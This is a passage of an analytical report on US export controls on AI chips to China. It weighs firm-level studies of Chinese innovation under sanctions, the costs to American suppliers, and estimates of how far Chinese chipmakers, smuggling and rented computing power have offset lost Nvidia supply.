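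*To regulate or not* (2019) adds time by modelling a race in which developers must complete a number of steps. Those who ignore safety work faster and avoid its cost, but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. A developer that works 1.5 times as fast by ignoring safety finishes a 100-step race in 67 rounds instead of 100. In a simplified version with two developers and no cost of safety, each wins half the time if both are safe. If only one ignores safety, it always finishes first, so it benefits unless its chance of disaster is above one half. The paper's stated reason for using a model is that there is not enough data about the race.

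*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) notes that models of competition between AI companies typically find that the companies sacrifice safety to compete, under a wide range of assumptions. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they generally assume a trade-off between safety and performance or speed. A developer whose customers valued reliability might gain from being careful. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), which also models users and regulators, says that researchers should test its predictions against real behaviour.

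A limited search of preprints found no stock-and-flow model of an AI race or of chip controls, though one may exist elsewhere. *GPS-Bench* (2026) comes closer to modeling chip controls, but it simulates negotiations between governments and companies, not quantities of chips. Each simulated actor received a description of its real counterpart's record, aims and limits. None of the 77 coalitions they formed included both the American and Chinese sides. The actors instead invested in two rival supply chains, a kind of compensating feedback that could offset an export control.

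The split may simply reflect the positions the researchers gave the actors. It also depended on the instructions, since 37 of 72 coalitions crossed the divide when the researchers required each actor to include a rival partner. Those coalitions agreed on measures such as limited trade in less powerful chips and joint research on older ones, but did not trade the most advanced chips. The simulation can suggest possible responses and bargains, but it can't show how many chips a new supply chain would replace or how soon.

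A model of chip controls would also need to distinguish chips from the AI models trained on them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of when developers should let others download their models, argues that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. Governments also can't recall copies held abroad. Chips wear out, but the stock of published models has almost no outflow, even if newer models make old ones less useful. A control could therefore reduce a country's supply of chips for years while the models available to its companies kept improving.

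## Firm-level studies of export controls and Chinese innovation

The United States restricts technology exports to China partly to slow Chinese progress in fields with military uses. If Chinese firms respond by inventing replacements, their research is compensating feedback, which could eventually cancel the policy's effect. Economists have measured parts of this response using the records of individual firms. Most use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group affected by a policy with the change in a similar, unaffected group.

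### The 2007 China Rule

In July 2006, the US Commerce Department released a draft rule to restrict exports to China of 77 categories of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. After public comments, officials considered how useful each category was to the military, how much of it the United States exported and whether other countries sold it, and dropped 18. The final rule of June 2007 covered the remaining 59. American exporters needed a licence if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use in China, and many avoided any sale that looked risky.

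*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled categories before 2007 with firms that had imported at least one of the 18 dropped categories and no controlled ones. Both groups bought specialised goods that American officials had considered restricting, so they are more alike than importers in general. The table shows how outcomes changed at the affected firms relative to the comparison firms, using data up to 2013.

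| Outcome | Share of firms with any (percentage points) | Amount (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the US | −18.2 | −89.5 |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −10.1 | −55.4 |
| R&D spending | +3.6 | +49.1 |
| All patent applications | +2.8 | +41.3 |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | +1.1 | +65.1 |
| Other patent applications | +2.9 | +41.6 |
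| Inventors named on applications | +2.3 | +30.4 |

Critics of the rule had predicted that China would turn to other foreign suppliers or make the goods itself, and that its firms would innovate more. The affected importers did not find enough other foreign suppliers to replace the American ones, but they did innovate more. More of them began to patent in other fields than in the controlled ones, which suggests they went well beyond replacing what they had lost. A firm that can no longer buy a component might, for example, redesign its product to work without it. In the short run, the firms' sales still fell by 3.4 per cent and their capital by 5.7 per cent.

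Among Chinese companies that supplied these importers with goods of the controlled types, patent applications related to those goods rose by 361 per cent. The absolute increase was only 0.07 applications per firm a year, which implies that the average supplier had previously filed about 0.02 a year. If all 1,321 suppliers in the affected group had filed at these rates, their combined applications would have risen from about 25 a year to about 120.

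The supplier estimate also has a timing problem. The tax records that show who sold to whom begin in 2014, so Liu and colleagues applied the 2014 network to earlier years. A company that learned to make a controlled component after 2007 was more likely to have these importers as customers by 2014. Some suppliers may therefore be in the sample because they innovated. The same could be true of the comparison suppliers, but less so, because their customers could still import.

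The evidence on the importers' patents is firmer than the evidence on their R&D spending. When Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a closely matched one, patents still rose, but the effect on R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. The number of patents that the Chinese patent office later granted also rose. Because the office is supposed to reject applications that copy existing foreign technology, Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that firms were not merely copying.

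A harder objection is that officials kept the categories with the most military value, and the Chinese government may have started to support research in the same fields around 2007 for its own reasons. If so, the importers of those goods would have patented more even without the American rule. Liu and colleagues found no difference in the two groups' patenting trends before 2007. This rules out support that had already raised patenting by then, but not support that began at about the same time as the rule.

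### Patents at firms on the Entity List

The US Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports by buyer rather than by product. Foreign organisations on the list can receive controlled American goods and technology only under licence, and officials refuse licences by default for most of the Chinese firms listed. The list included 3 Chinese firms in 1997 and 345 in 2022.

*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank working paper, found that listing reduces innovation. Cao and colleagues matched firms listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patent histories. Patent applications at the listed firms fell by 9.9 per cent relative to their matches. The fall was 14.0 per cent when patents were weighted by later citations, so quality seems to have dropped as well as quantity.

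The decline came entirely from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. From 2002 to 2012, US inventors contributed to about a third of the Chinese patents granted through the American, European and international systems, but only about 6 per cent of those granted in China. After listing, sanctioned firms had fewer American inventors per patent and more from advanced Asian economies. Sanctioned firms without American partners filed more patents overall, although the effect was not significant among those already patenting in a given year.

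Listing may not be the only reason the partnerships ended. Relations between the two countries were worsening, and in 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also discouraged scientific collaboration. Cao and colleagues control for changes that affect a whole sector, but the equation they report has no separate term for a general decline in joint research at Chinese firms with American partners, listed or not. Part of what they attribute to listing could therefore be this wider decline.

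### Why the results differ

An importer affected by the 2007 rule lost access to particular goods, but it could still hire American inventors, buy other American technology and sell to foreign customers. It had a new reason to do research and could still do most of what it could before. A firm on the Entity List has the same reason to find replacements, but it also loses many of the tools, suppliers and partners that would help.

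This explanation fits the split within Cao and colleagues' sample, where the firms without American partners behaved more like the importers in the 2007 study. The mix of firms could reverse the average effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that a control raises patenting by 15 per cent at firms without American partners and lowers it by 25 per cent at firms with them. If the two kinds of firm are otherwise equal and 60 per cent have partners, patenting falls by 9 per cent on average. If only 10 per cent have partners, it rises by 11 per cent. Researchers could test this explanation by dividing the importers in the 2007 study by whether they had American partners.

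The firms also started with different numbers of patents, but this probably explains little of the difference in their responses. Firms on the Entity List had filed many more patents than other Chinese firms, and a 50% increase is easier to achieve from a very low number than at a company that already runs a large laboratory. However, Liu and colleagues found a larger patenting response at importers that had applied for patents before 2007 than at those that had not.

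The difference in period doesn't convincingly explain the different results either. Chinese firms were much more capable by the late 2010s than in 2007, and Cao and colleagues found that listing did less damage to top innovators and to firms in sectors close to the American frontier. If growing capability were the main difference between the studies, the one covering the later period should have found the more positive effect, but it didn't.

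Both studies find more patenting upstream of the restricted technology, though they define "upstream" differently. Liu and colleagues use the term for companies that sell controlled types of goods to affected importers. Cao and colleagues use it for fields whose patents are cited by patents in sanctioned fields. They found a modest rise in patents in those fields and a decline downstream, in fields that draw on sanctioned technology. (Their conclusion mistakenly places the increase downstream, contradicting their estimates.) The rise is consistent with compensating feedback, since demand for Chinese alternatives should grow when foreign products disappear. The decline downstream suggests that these alternatives came too late, or were not good enough, for the firms that needed them.

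### Steady research budgets at shrinking firms

Several other studies found that firms on the Entity List became more innovative, often on the evidence that their R&D spending rose as a share of their assets. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, show how this measure can mislead. They studied manufacturing and information technology companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022, and matched sanctioned firms with others of similar productivity, capital per worker, ownership and subsidies. Sanctioned firms' R&D spending did not change significantly, but their assets fell by about 6 per cent. If a firm spends 5 million yuan on R&D and its assets fall from 100 million to 94 million, its ratio rises from 5 to about 5.3 per cent with no increase in R&D spending.

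The stable research budgets may have depended on government subsidies, which rose by about 23 per cent for sanctioned firms. The increase went mostly to firms whose suppliers faced a presumption of refusal, while firms whose licences officials judged case by case built up inventories instead. Hayakawa and Yang doubt that the Chinese government can afford to keep subsidising more firms as the list grows. Subsidies therefore weaken the control, but they also cost China money, which patent counts and research budgets don't show.

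The study could follow firms only until the year after listing, and the fall in assets was not significant under a second method. A new laboratory may take longer than a year to plan and staff, so the lack of an early effect on R&D is weak evidence about the effect after five years.

Huawei, the best-known company on the list, shows why a comparison group matters. Hayakawa and Yang report that its R&D spending rose from 131.6 billion yuan in 2019, the year it was added to the list, to 161.5 billion in 2022. That is about 7 per cent a year, compared with about 19 per cent a year from 2015 to 2018. The slower growth makes the increase weaker evidence of defiance than it would be on its own. Huawei also spent 30 per cent more in 2019 than in 2018, so a judgement about the effect of the listing depends heavily on which years one compares.

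Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), researchers at the American non-profit MITRE, found much greater damage to firms' finances. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* covers 149 sanctioned firms, public and private, between 2012 and 2024. On average, listing reduced revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and total assets by 36 per cent. The losses grew over time, with revenue down 35 per cent after one year and 82 per cent after five. Yet listing had no significant effect on the solvency ratio, a measure of whether a firm can meet its debts. Albertson and colleagues conclude that listing makes firms smaller but does not usually put them out of business.

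Their conclusion about survival is weaker than their conclusion about size. They included a sanctioned firm only if it had at least three years of data after it was listed, which leaves out any firm that closed quickly. They acknowledge that this biases the sample towards survivors. The 149 firms in the sample are also only about an eighth of the 1,227 Chinese organisations they found on the list.

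Even the fall in revenue may overstate the loss to China. A sanctioned firm could move contracts, staff and patents to a new company not on the list, and Albertson and colleagues say they could not observe this systematically in their data. If a firm with revenue of 100 million yuan moved 40 million to a new affiliate and lost 18 million in sales, its own revenue would fall by 58 per cent but the group's by only 18 per cent. Hayakawa and Yang, who treated every publicly traded company in a sanctioned group as sanctioned, found no significant change in total income. Transfers within groups could explain part of the gap between the studies, as could differences in the firms they cover.

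### New suppliers at home and abroad

Chinese companies can gain customers that their American rivals lose. Liu, Ruan and Zheng, in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, examined whether investors expected this when the US government added firms to the Entity List. They measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's return that general market movements do not explain, from ten days before each announcement to ten days after. Chinese suppliers of the sanctioned firms gained 3.48 per cent, while American suppliers lost 2.93 per cent.

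Share prices reflect investors' expectations, and investors may have expected subsidies as much as sales. But Liu, Ruan and Zheng also found that Chinese suppliers innovated more after the listings, as did competitors that had imported the same goods from the United States. State-owned firms led both increases, whereas private firms drove the response to the 2007 rule. Between the rule and the listings, the Chinese government had launched large industrial programmes, including Made in China 2025, and it may have relied on state-owned firms to find replacements for US goods.

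Liu, Ruan and Zheng also found more innovation at the sanctioned firms themselves, which contradicts Cao and colleagues. But Liu, Ruan and Zheng's sample contains only 46 sanctioned firms, all publicly traded in mainland China. Such companies can raise money from investors and may attract more state support than the typical sanctioned firm. The disagreement is a reason not to treat the World Bank result as settled.

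Companies outside the US can also replace US suppliers. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined four rounds of US controls on semiconductor products between 2020 and 2023. It used monthly trade data to compare products that the controls covered with products and destinations that they did not. The controls reduced US chip exports to China by 21 per cent. Other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66.2 per cent, or roughly $11.5 billion above the annual average before the controls. The increase was 139 per cent for the EU and 65 per cent for Japan, while Taiwan's exports fell.

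US exports of equipment did not fall significantly, so the additional equipment did not simply replace American equipment. Bonnet and colleagues suggest that China adjusted its imports because it feared tighter restrictions. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023, so Chinese chipmakers had good reason to buy early. Early purchases should reduce later orders, but the machines can keep making chips for years. This response therefore resembles the growing factory capacity in the simple supply model more than the smuggling that stops when a shortage ends.

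China was also expanding its chip industry under plans that preceded the controls. The comparison removes the effect of those plans only if they would have raised imports of controlled and uncontrolled products at similar rates. If they favoured chipmaking equipment, some of the 66 per cent would have happened without American action.

### China's rare-earth quotas

China itself restricted exports in 2010, when it cut its quotas for rare earths, a group of metals needed for magnets and electronics, during a dispute with Japan over the Senkaku Islands. Alfaro and colleagues (2025) studied the effects. According to Liu and colleagues, the cuts led to new sources of supply and more innovation in industries worldwide that depend on rare earths. Albertson and colleagues report that those industries also exported more from countries outside China.

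The countries that lost supply in the rare-earth case did not include China. The result therefore makes it less likely that Chinese firms' increased innovation under restrictions is due entirely to Chinese subsidies or to a patent system that rewards large numbers of applications. Juhász (2018), whose work Liu and colleagues cite, also found that the blockade of France during the Napoleonic Wars led French producers to adopt mechanised cotton spinning, with lasting effects on industry.

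The comparison with chips is imperfect because chips may be harder to replace than rare earths in some ways and easier in others. China's rare earth quotas affected buyers in many countries at once, so anyone who found a substitute had a large international market, whereas a Chinese maker of replacement chips may have to rely mainly on customers at home. Companies that used rare earths could also work on needing less of them with the knowledge they already had, but a firm that loses access to an advanced chip may lose access to the expertise behind it. However, chip designs and manufacturing methods can spread once one company has mastered them, while a shortage of ore can't end until someone finds and mines more.

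### The cost to American suppliers

An export control can also weaken the country that imposes it. If American companies lose Chinese customers and then spend less on research, the lead the control is supposed to protect will shrink even if Chinese firms do nothing new. This would be a reinforcing loop, because weaker products would bring in less revenue for the next round of research.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, found that affected American companies stopped selling to the targeted Chinese firms. An earlier version, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, estimated that these suppliers lost $130 billion in stock-market value and found that their profits and employment also fell. The suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that the controls did not target, and showed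 no sign of moving their supply chains to the United States or friendly countries. According to Albertson and colleagues, this research also found that the Chinese customers offset the loss by forming new links with Chinese and other non-American suppliers.

The $130 billion is a fall in the companies' market value, which depends on the profits investors expect over many years. It is not comparable with a yearly loss of sales, such as the one estimated in *Decoupling Risks*, a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF modelled the loss of the whole Chinese market for American chip companies, which goes much further than the existing controls. In the first year, the companies would lose about $77 billion in revenue and spend about $14 billion less on R&D. In a milder scenario based on the Entity List, revenue would fall by about $8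 billion and R&D spending by about $1 billion.

These figures follow from the model's assumptions. For the Entity List scenario, ITIF assumed that companies would lose 10 per cent of their Chinese revenue and continue to spend 17.7 per cent of revenue on R&D. Every $100 of lost sales therefore removes $17.70 from research. A company could protect its research budget by accepting lower profits, or cut it by a larger percentage than revenue fell. ITIF considers the constant share a conservative assumption, because companies tend to reduce the share when revenue falls.

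The model also assumes that other suppliers replace every dollar of lost American sales, so the offset share for supply to China is 1 from the first year. Mainland Chinese companies would gain only about $9 billion of the $77 billion, and South Korean companies would gain the most, about $21 billion. Under these assumptions, a complete ban would hurt American companies and leave the dollar value of China's chip supply unchanged. That may be roughly right for common chips that several countries make, but it is much less plausible for advanced AI chips with few alternatives.

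The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, found no damage to research from US export controls. Its study, *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, compares R&D spending at 30 leading chip companies in the two years before and after each of two controls. After the US government put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, spending rose by about 30 per cent both at companies that lost sales and at those that did not. After the October 2022 controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, it rose by 68 per cent at affected companies and 27 per cent at the others.

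The comparison for 2022 can't isolate the effect of the controls because the companies that lost Chinese sales largely made AI chips or the equipment to produce them, and demand for their products was rising sharply elsewhere. If their R&D spending would have risen by 80 per cent without the controls, then the controls reduced it by about 7 per cent, even though it grew faster than at any comparable group of companies. CSIS offers the AI boom and government support for the chip industry as possible explanations.

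The New York Fed and CSIS studies disagree less than they appear to. The New York Fed study covers all industries and measures value, profits and jobs, while the CSIS study measures research spending at some of the most profitable companies in one industry. A company can lose a valuable market and still increase its research budget. Studies of patents also find harm to some American companies but not others. Cao and colleagues found no overall change among American firms in sanctioned technology fields, but a significant decline at those that had worked with Chinese inventors. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found less innovation at American companies that supplied sanctioned firms.

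The long-run danger may be greater for equipment makers than for AI chip designers. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that the controls have led Chinese chipmakers to remove American tools from their production lines, even tools they could still buy, because they no longer trust American suppliers. A chipmaker that has rebuilt its production around Japanese or Chinese machines may not switch back if the controls end, and two years of R&D spending data would not show that loss.

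### From patents to chips

Patent counts cannot be converted directly into an offset share. A patent application describes an invention but does not show that a factory can make the product reliably, in large numbers or at a price customers will pay. If a control removed 100 units of a component and Chinese firms filed 50 patents for alternatives, the offset share could be anything from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the response to the 2007 rule led to lasting technological upgrading or substantially higher productivity.

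The 2007 rule was also much narrower than a control on frontier chips. It applied to military uses, some Chinese firms could get advance approval to buy the goods, and imports never fell to zero. The October 2022 controls restricted both advanced chips and the equipment for making them, so a Chinese company trying to replace the chips has to work without some of the machines it needs, or replace those too. This should slow the response, as the decline in patents downstream of sanctioned fields suggests. But the market for AI chips is so large that the reward for success is far greater than it was for most goods on the 2007 list. The firm-level studies don't show which effect is stronger, since none estimates how the 2022 controls changed innovation at Chinese chip companies.

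Difference-in-differences also misses any response that the affected and comparison firms share, because it measures only how much more the affected firms changed. If the Chinese government reacted to the controls by subsidising research at every chip company, patents would rise in both groups and the estimated effect could be zero. Hayakawa and Yang mention a similar possibility to explain why they found no change in R&D. The method can also overstate the effect if affected firms hire engineers away from comparison firms, because research then moves between the groups without increasing the national total. Detecting either problem requires figures for the whole industry.

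## China's chip supply and AI models under export controls

Figures for the whole Chinese market can capture responses that comparisons between firms miss. The American company Nvidia leads the world market for AI accelerators, chips built to train or run AI models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Nvidia had about 95 per cent of Chinese sales before the controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Published figures for its Chinese share in 2026 range from zero to 34 per cent. How much of the lost supply China has replaced depends on whether one counts chips or computing power, and on which government kept the chips out, because by 2026 Beijing was restricting purchases too.

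### Rules from Washington and Beijing

The US has repeatedly revised its export rules since 2022 (Business Standard, *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*). The table lists the main decisions on both sides.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them |
| October 2023 | The US tightens its limits to catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China, and covers Chinese companies' operations abroad |
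| December 2024 | The US tightens its rules on chips and chipmaking equipment again |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration announces a worldwide licence requirement, which the Trump administration later declines to enforce |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers |
| August 2026 | Beijing lets the first H200s into the mainland |
| November 2026 | The US restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping licensed chips to China |

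The 2022 rule covered chips above a set level of performance, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fall just below it. After officials tightened the limits in 2023, Nvidia sold the H20, with computing power reduced to comply. Like Vermont's lots of slightly more than ten acres, these chips met the letter of the rule. They may not have defeated its purpose, which was to leave China with weaker chips. The H800 is the one most likely to have defeated that purpose. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, relied on it for the V3 and R1 models. The US government later required licences for the H20 as well, which left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock.

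Trump then loosened the policy. The H200 is much stronger than the H20, though it is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. In January, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, BIS (2026), replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips below two limits. One limit is on computing power and the other is on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data. Limiting both leaves designers less room to make up for weak computing with fast memory. The rule also caps shipments of each product to China at half the number shipped to American customers.

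Officials approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but few arrived. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) describes a stalemate at customs. American rules required Chinese buyers to use H200s inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad. Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July. A month later, Beijing began to issue import licences case by case, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

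Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November, it announced that it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why. By then, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. American licences were therefore a poor measure of Chinese supply.

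Chinese companies that could not buy a chip could still rent one over the internet, for example in a Singapore data centre, and the November 2026 rule restricts this. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips. They also need licences for most sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

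This threshold gives companies a new reason to look for ways round it. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company might rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. This would help little with training one very large model, which needs chips that can exchange data quickly, but it could work well for running models that are already trained. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, and inspectors may find it hard to tell from outside whether rented chips are running such a system or training a language model.

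The first effects went beyond China. Nvidia paused orders from data centre operators in four South-East Asian countries, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, and a suspended Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals to the US was close to coming back into force. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested letting China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips after two or three years, when better ones are available. Such a policy would keep China's chip supply a fixed number of years behind instead of cutting it off.

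### Counting the chips

The most recent count comes from the market research company IDC, in a report that Reuters saw and The Standard (2026) describes. IDC divides accelerators into graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers most often use for training, and other types, which include chips for specific tasks such as running trained models. The figures for a year earlier can be calculated from IDC's growth rates. For example, the GPU count fell by 26 per cent to 991,000, so it was about 1.34 million the year before.

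| Shipments in China | First half of 2025 (derived) | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1.34 million | 991,000 | −26% |
| Other accelerators | 0.56 million | 1.016 million | nearly +80% |
| All accelerators | 1.90 million | 2.008 million | about +5% |
| Nvidia | 1.21 million | 678,000 | −44% |
| All other suppliers | 0.69 million | 1.33 million | about +92% |

Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000, while other suppliers' shipments rose by about 640,000. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, accounted for about two-fifths of that rise, as its shipments grew from more than 300,000 to 572,000. Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks also increased their shipments. In units, the other suppliers' gain was about 1.2 times Nvidia's loss, and this ratio is the apparent offset share.

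That number depends heavily on the starting point. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese news site Guancha that put the 2025 total at 4 million accelerators, including 2.2 million from Nvidia. If these figures count the same products as IDC's, Nvidia shipped about 990,000 in the second half of 2025 and other suppliers about 1.11 million. From then to early 2026, Nvidia's shipments would have fallen by about 310,000 while other suppliers' rose by about 220,000. The apparent offset share would then be 0.7, and the total market would have shrunk slightly.

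Neither figure is a true offset share, because controls were in force in every one of these periods. Without them, Nvidia would probably have sold far more than 1.21 million, because demand for AI chips has grown fast. Some of the growth at Chinese companies would also have happened without controls. If half of the other suppliers' growth since early 2025 would have happened anyway, the apparent offset share falls from 1.2 to 0.6, before accounting for the growth Nvidia missed.

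### Why Nvidia's share is anything from zero to 34 per cent

| Nvidia's share | Period | Source and scope |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | May 2026 | Huang, when Nvidia was officially shipping no new accelerators to China |
| 8% | 2026, forecast | Bernstein, an investment research firm |
| 34% | First half of 2026 | IDC, all accelerators by number |
| 40% | 2025 | Bernstein |
| 55% | 2025 | Guancha, all accelerators by number |

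Huang was describing Nvidia's official business at one moment, while IDC counted chips that reached the market over six months. Even so, 678,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's claim that its share is zero. IDC did not specify which products it counted, or whether they included smuggled, banned chips. Some could also be less powerful models that need no licence, or chips that Nvidia had sold earlier and distributors still had in stock.

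The answer affects the conclusion about replacement. If none of the 678,000 belonged in the count, China received 1.33 million accelerators in the first half of 2026, about 30 per cent fewer than a year earlier. If most were smuggled chips of the latest generation, China's total computing power could have grown even though the number of chips barely changed.

Forecasts have been even less stable. In December 2025, the research firm TrendForce expected Chinese chips to take about half of the country's high-end market in 2026, but by the following summer it expected nearly 90 per cent. A high Chinese share can also coincide with a severe shortage, since Chinese companies could reach 90 per cent simply because foreign chips had left the market.

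Chinese companies supplied about 1.64 million of the 4 million accelerators shipped in 2025. To supply 90 per cent of a market that size, they would need to make 3.6 million, 2.2 times as many. TrendForce expects their high-end shipments to grow by about 83 per cent. If all their shipments grew at that rate, they would reach 3 million, which is 90 per cent of a market of only 3.3 million, one-sixth smaller than in 2025. IDC instead expects the total market to grow by 19 per cent in 2026. Based on Guancha's figure for 2025, that would require about 2.75 million chips in the second half of 2026, over a third more than in the first half.

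### Counting computing power

Chip counts do not reflect differences in computing power. To make up for the computing power of Nvidia's missing 530,000 chips, the other suppliers' 640,000 extra chips would each need to be about 83 per cent as powerful as an Nvidia chip. Whether they are depends on which Nvidia chip they are compared with.

In early 2025, the main Nvidia accelerator that China could buy legally was the stripped-down H20. Huawei's Ascend 950PR performs somewhere between Nvidia's H100 and H200 and has an estimated 2.8 times the performance of the H20, according to Tom's Hardware, although that estimate can't be verified because the H20 doesn't support the number format it is based on. Replacing an H20 with a 950PR is therefore probably a gain. But Huawei expected full-scale shipments of the 950PR only in the second half of 2026, so many of the chips it shipped in the first half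 were probably older and weaker. Without the controls, Chinese companies would have been buying Nvidia's newest chips, for which even the 950PR is a poor substitute.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Huawei gets round the shortage with stockpiled foreign memory, smuggled memory and slower alternatives. With Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could remain around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei comes close to 4 per cent, roughly three-quarters of its output will depend on these other sources. Some of them are temporary, since stockpiles run out.

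Epoch AI's estimate allows a rough calculation of how much of the computing power China lost to export controls Huawei could replace. Huang says China's AI chip market is worth $50 billion, presumably a year. Nvidia expected revenue of about $91 billion from May to July 2026, assuming no data centre sales to China, or about $364 billion a year at that rate. If Nvidia could have sold China another $50 billion worth of chips, the lost computing power would equal about 14 per cent of what it sells elsewhere. Huawei's 4 per cent would replace less than 30 per cent of that loss.

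This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Huang argues against the controls and has reason to make the lost market sound large. If it were worth half as much, Huawei would replace up to nearly 60 per cent of it. The calculation leaves out Alibaba, Cambricon and other Chinese suppliers, and it treats chips that Huawei would have made anyway as a response to the controls. Nvidia's revenue also includes products other than AI chips. Still, an offset share of around 0.3 or 0.5 is far below the 1.2 that unit counts suggest.

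China's chip factories also limit supply. SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, produces Huawei's 950PR without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits, because the machines for it cannot be sold to China. As a result, SMIC gets substantially fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend processors, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar technology. Demand for Huawei's chips jumped when DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, but at that pace a wafer SMIC started that month would not yield finished chips until December.

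SMIC plans to raise its most advanced production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. If it succeeds, a shortage of memory may limit Huawei more than factory capacity. Epoch AI expects this shortage to ease as Chinese memory production grows towards 2030, and the weaker performance of Huawei's chips to then become the main limit. It expects those chips to trail Nvidia's by roughly three to four years throughout that period, even if Huawei and its suppliers meet their targets.

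The equipment controls therefore slow the response to the chip controls. In the simple supply model, they lower k, the share of the remaining gap that new factories close each year. If a government had banned the chips but left the equipment on sale, supply would probably have recovered much faster.

Huawei can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 processors, but it draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. Plentiful electricity makes this approach easier to sustain, but a chip shortage limits it because each large cluster leaves fewer processors for other customers.

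### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies also use chips that production figures leave out. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. If the charges are accurate, this one scheme was worth slightly more than Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China in the quarter to October, the best quarter of the legal H200 trade, and about a twentieth of the market Huang describes.

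*Whack-a-Chip*, by Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), lists other ways companies got chips. They stockpiled them whenever they expected new restrictions, bought them through subsidiaries that were not on the Entity List, or rented them. The *Financial Times* found that two sanctioned Chinese companies, iFlytek and SenseTime, rented restricted A100 chips through a cloud provider. Stockpiles run down, and smuggling stops being profitable when a shortage ends, but a data centre abroad can serve Chinese customers for years.

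The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that a more recent study found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. Such patterns can indicate the type of chip but not where it was. A developer could have used smuggled chips in China or rented ones in Malaysia, and American rules largely allowed renting until November 2026.

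Renting may be the largest unknown in the calculation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses Epoch AI's data to put the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents, 5 per cent of which is about 1 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this unit compares a chip's peak speed with an H100's, so it ignores memory and how well chips work together.

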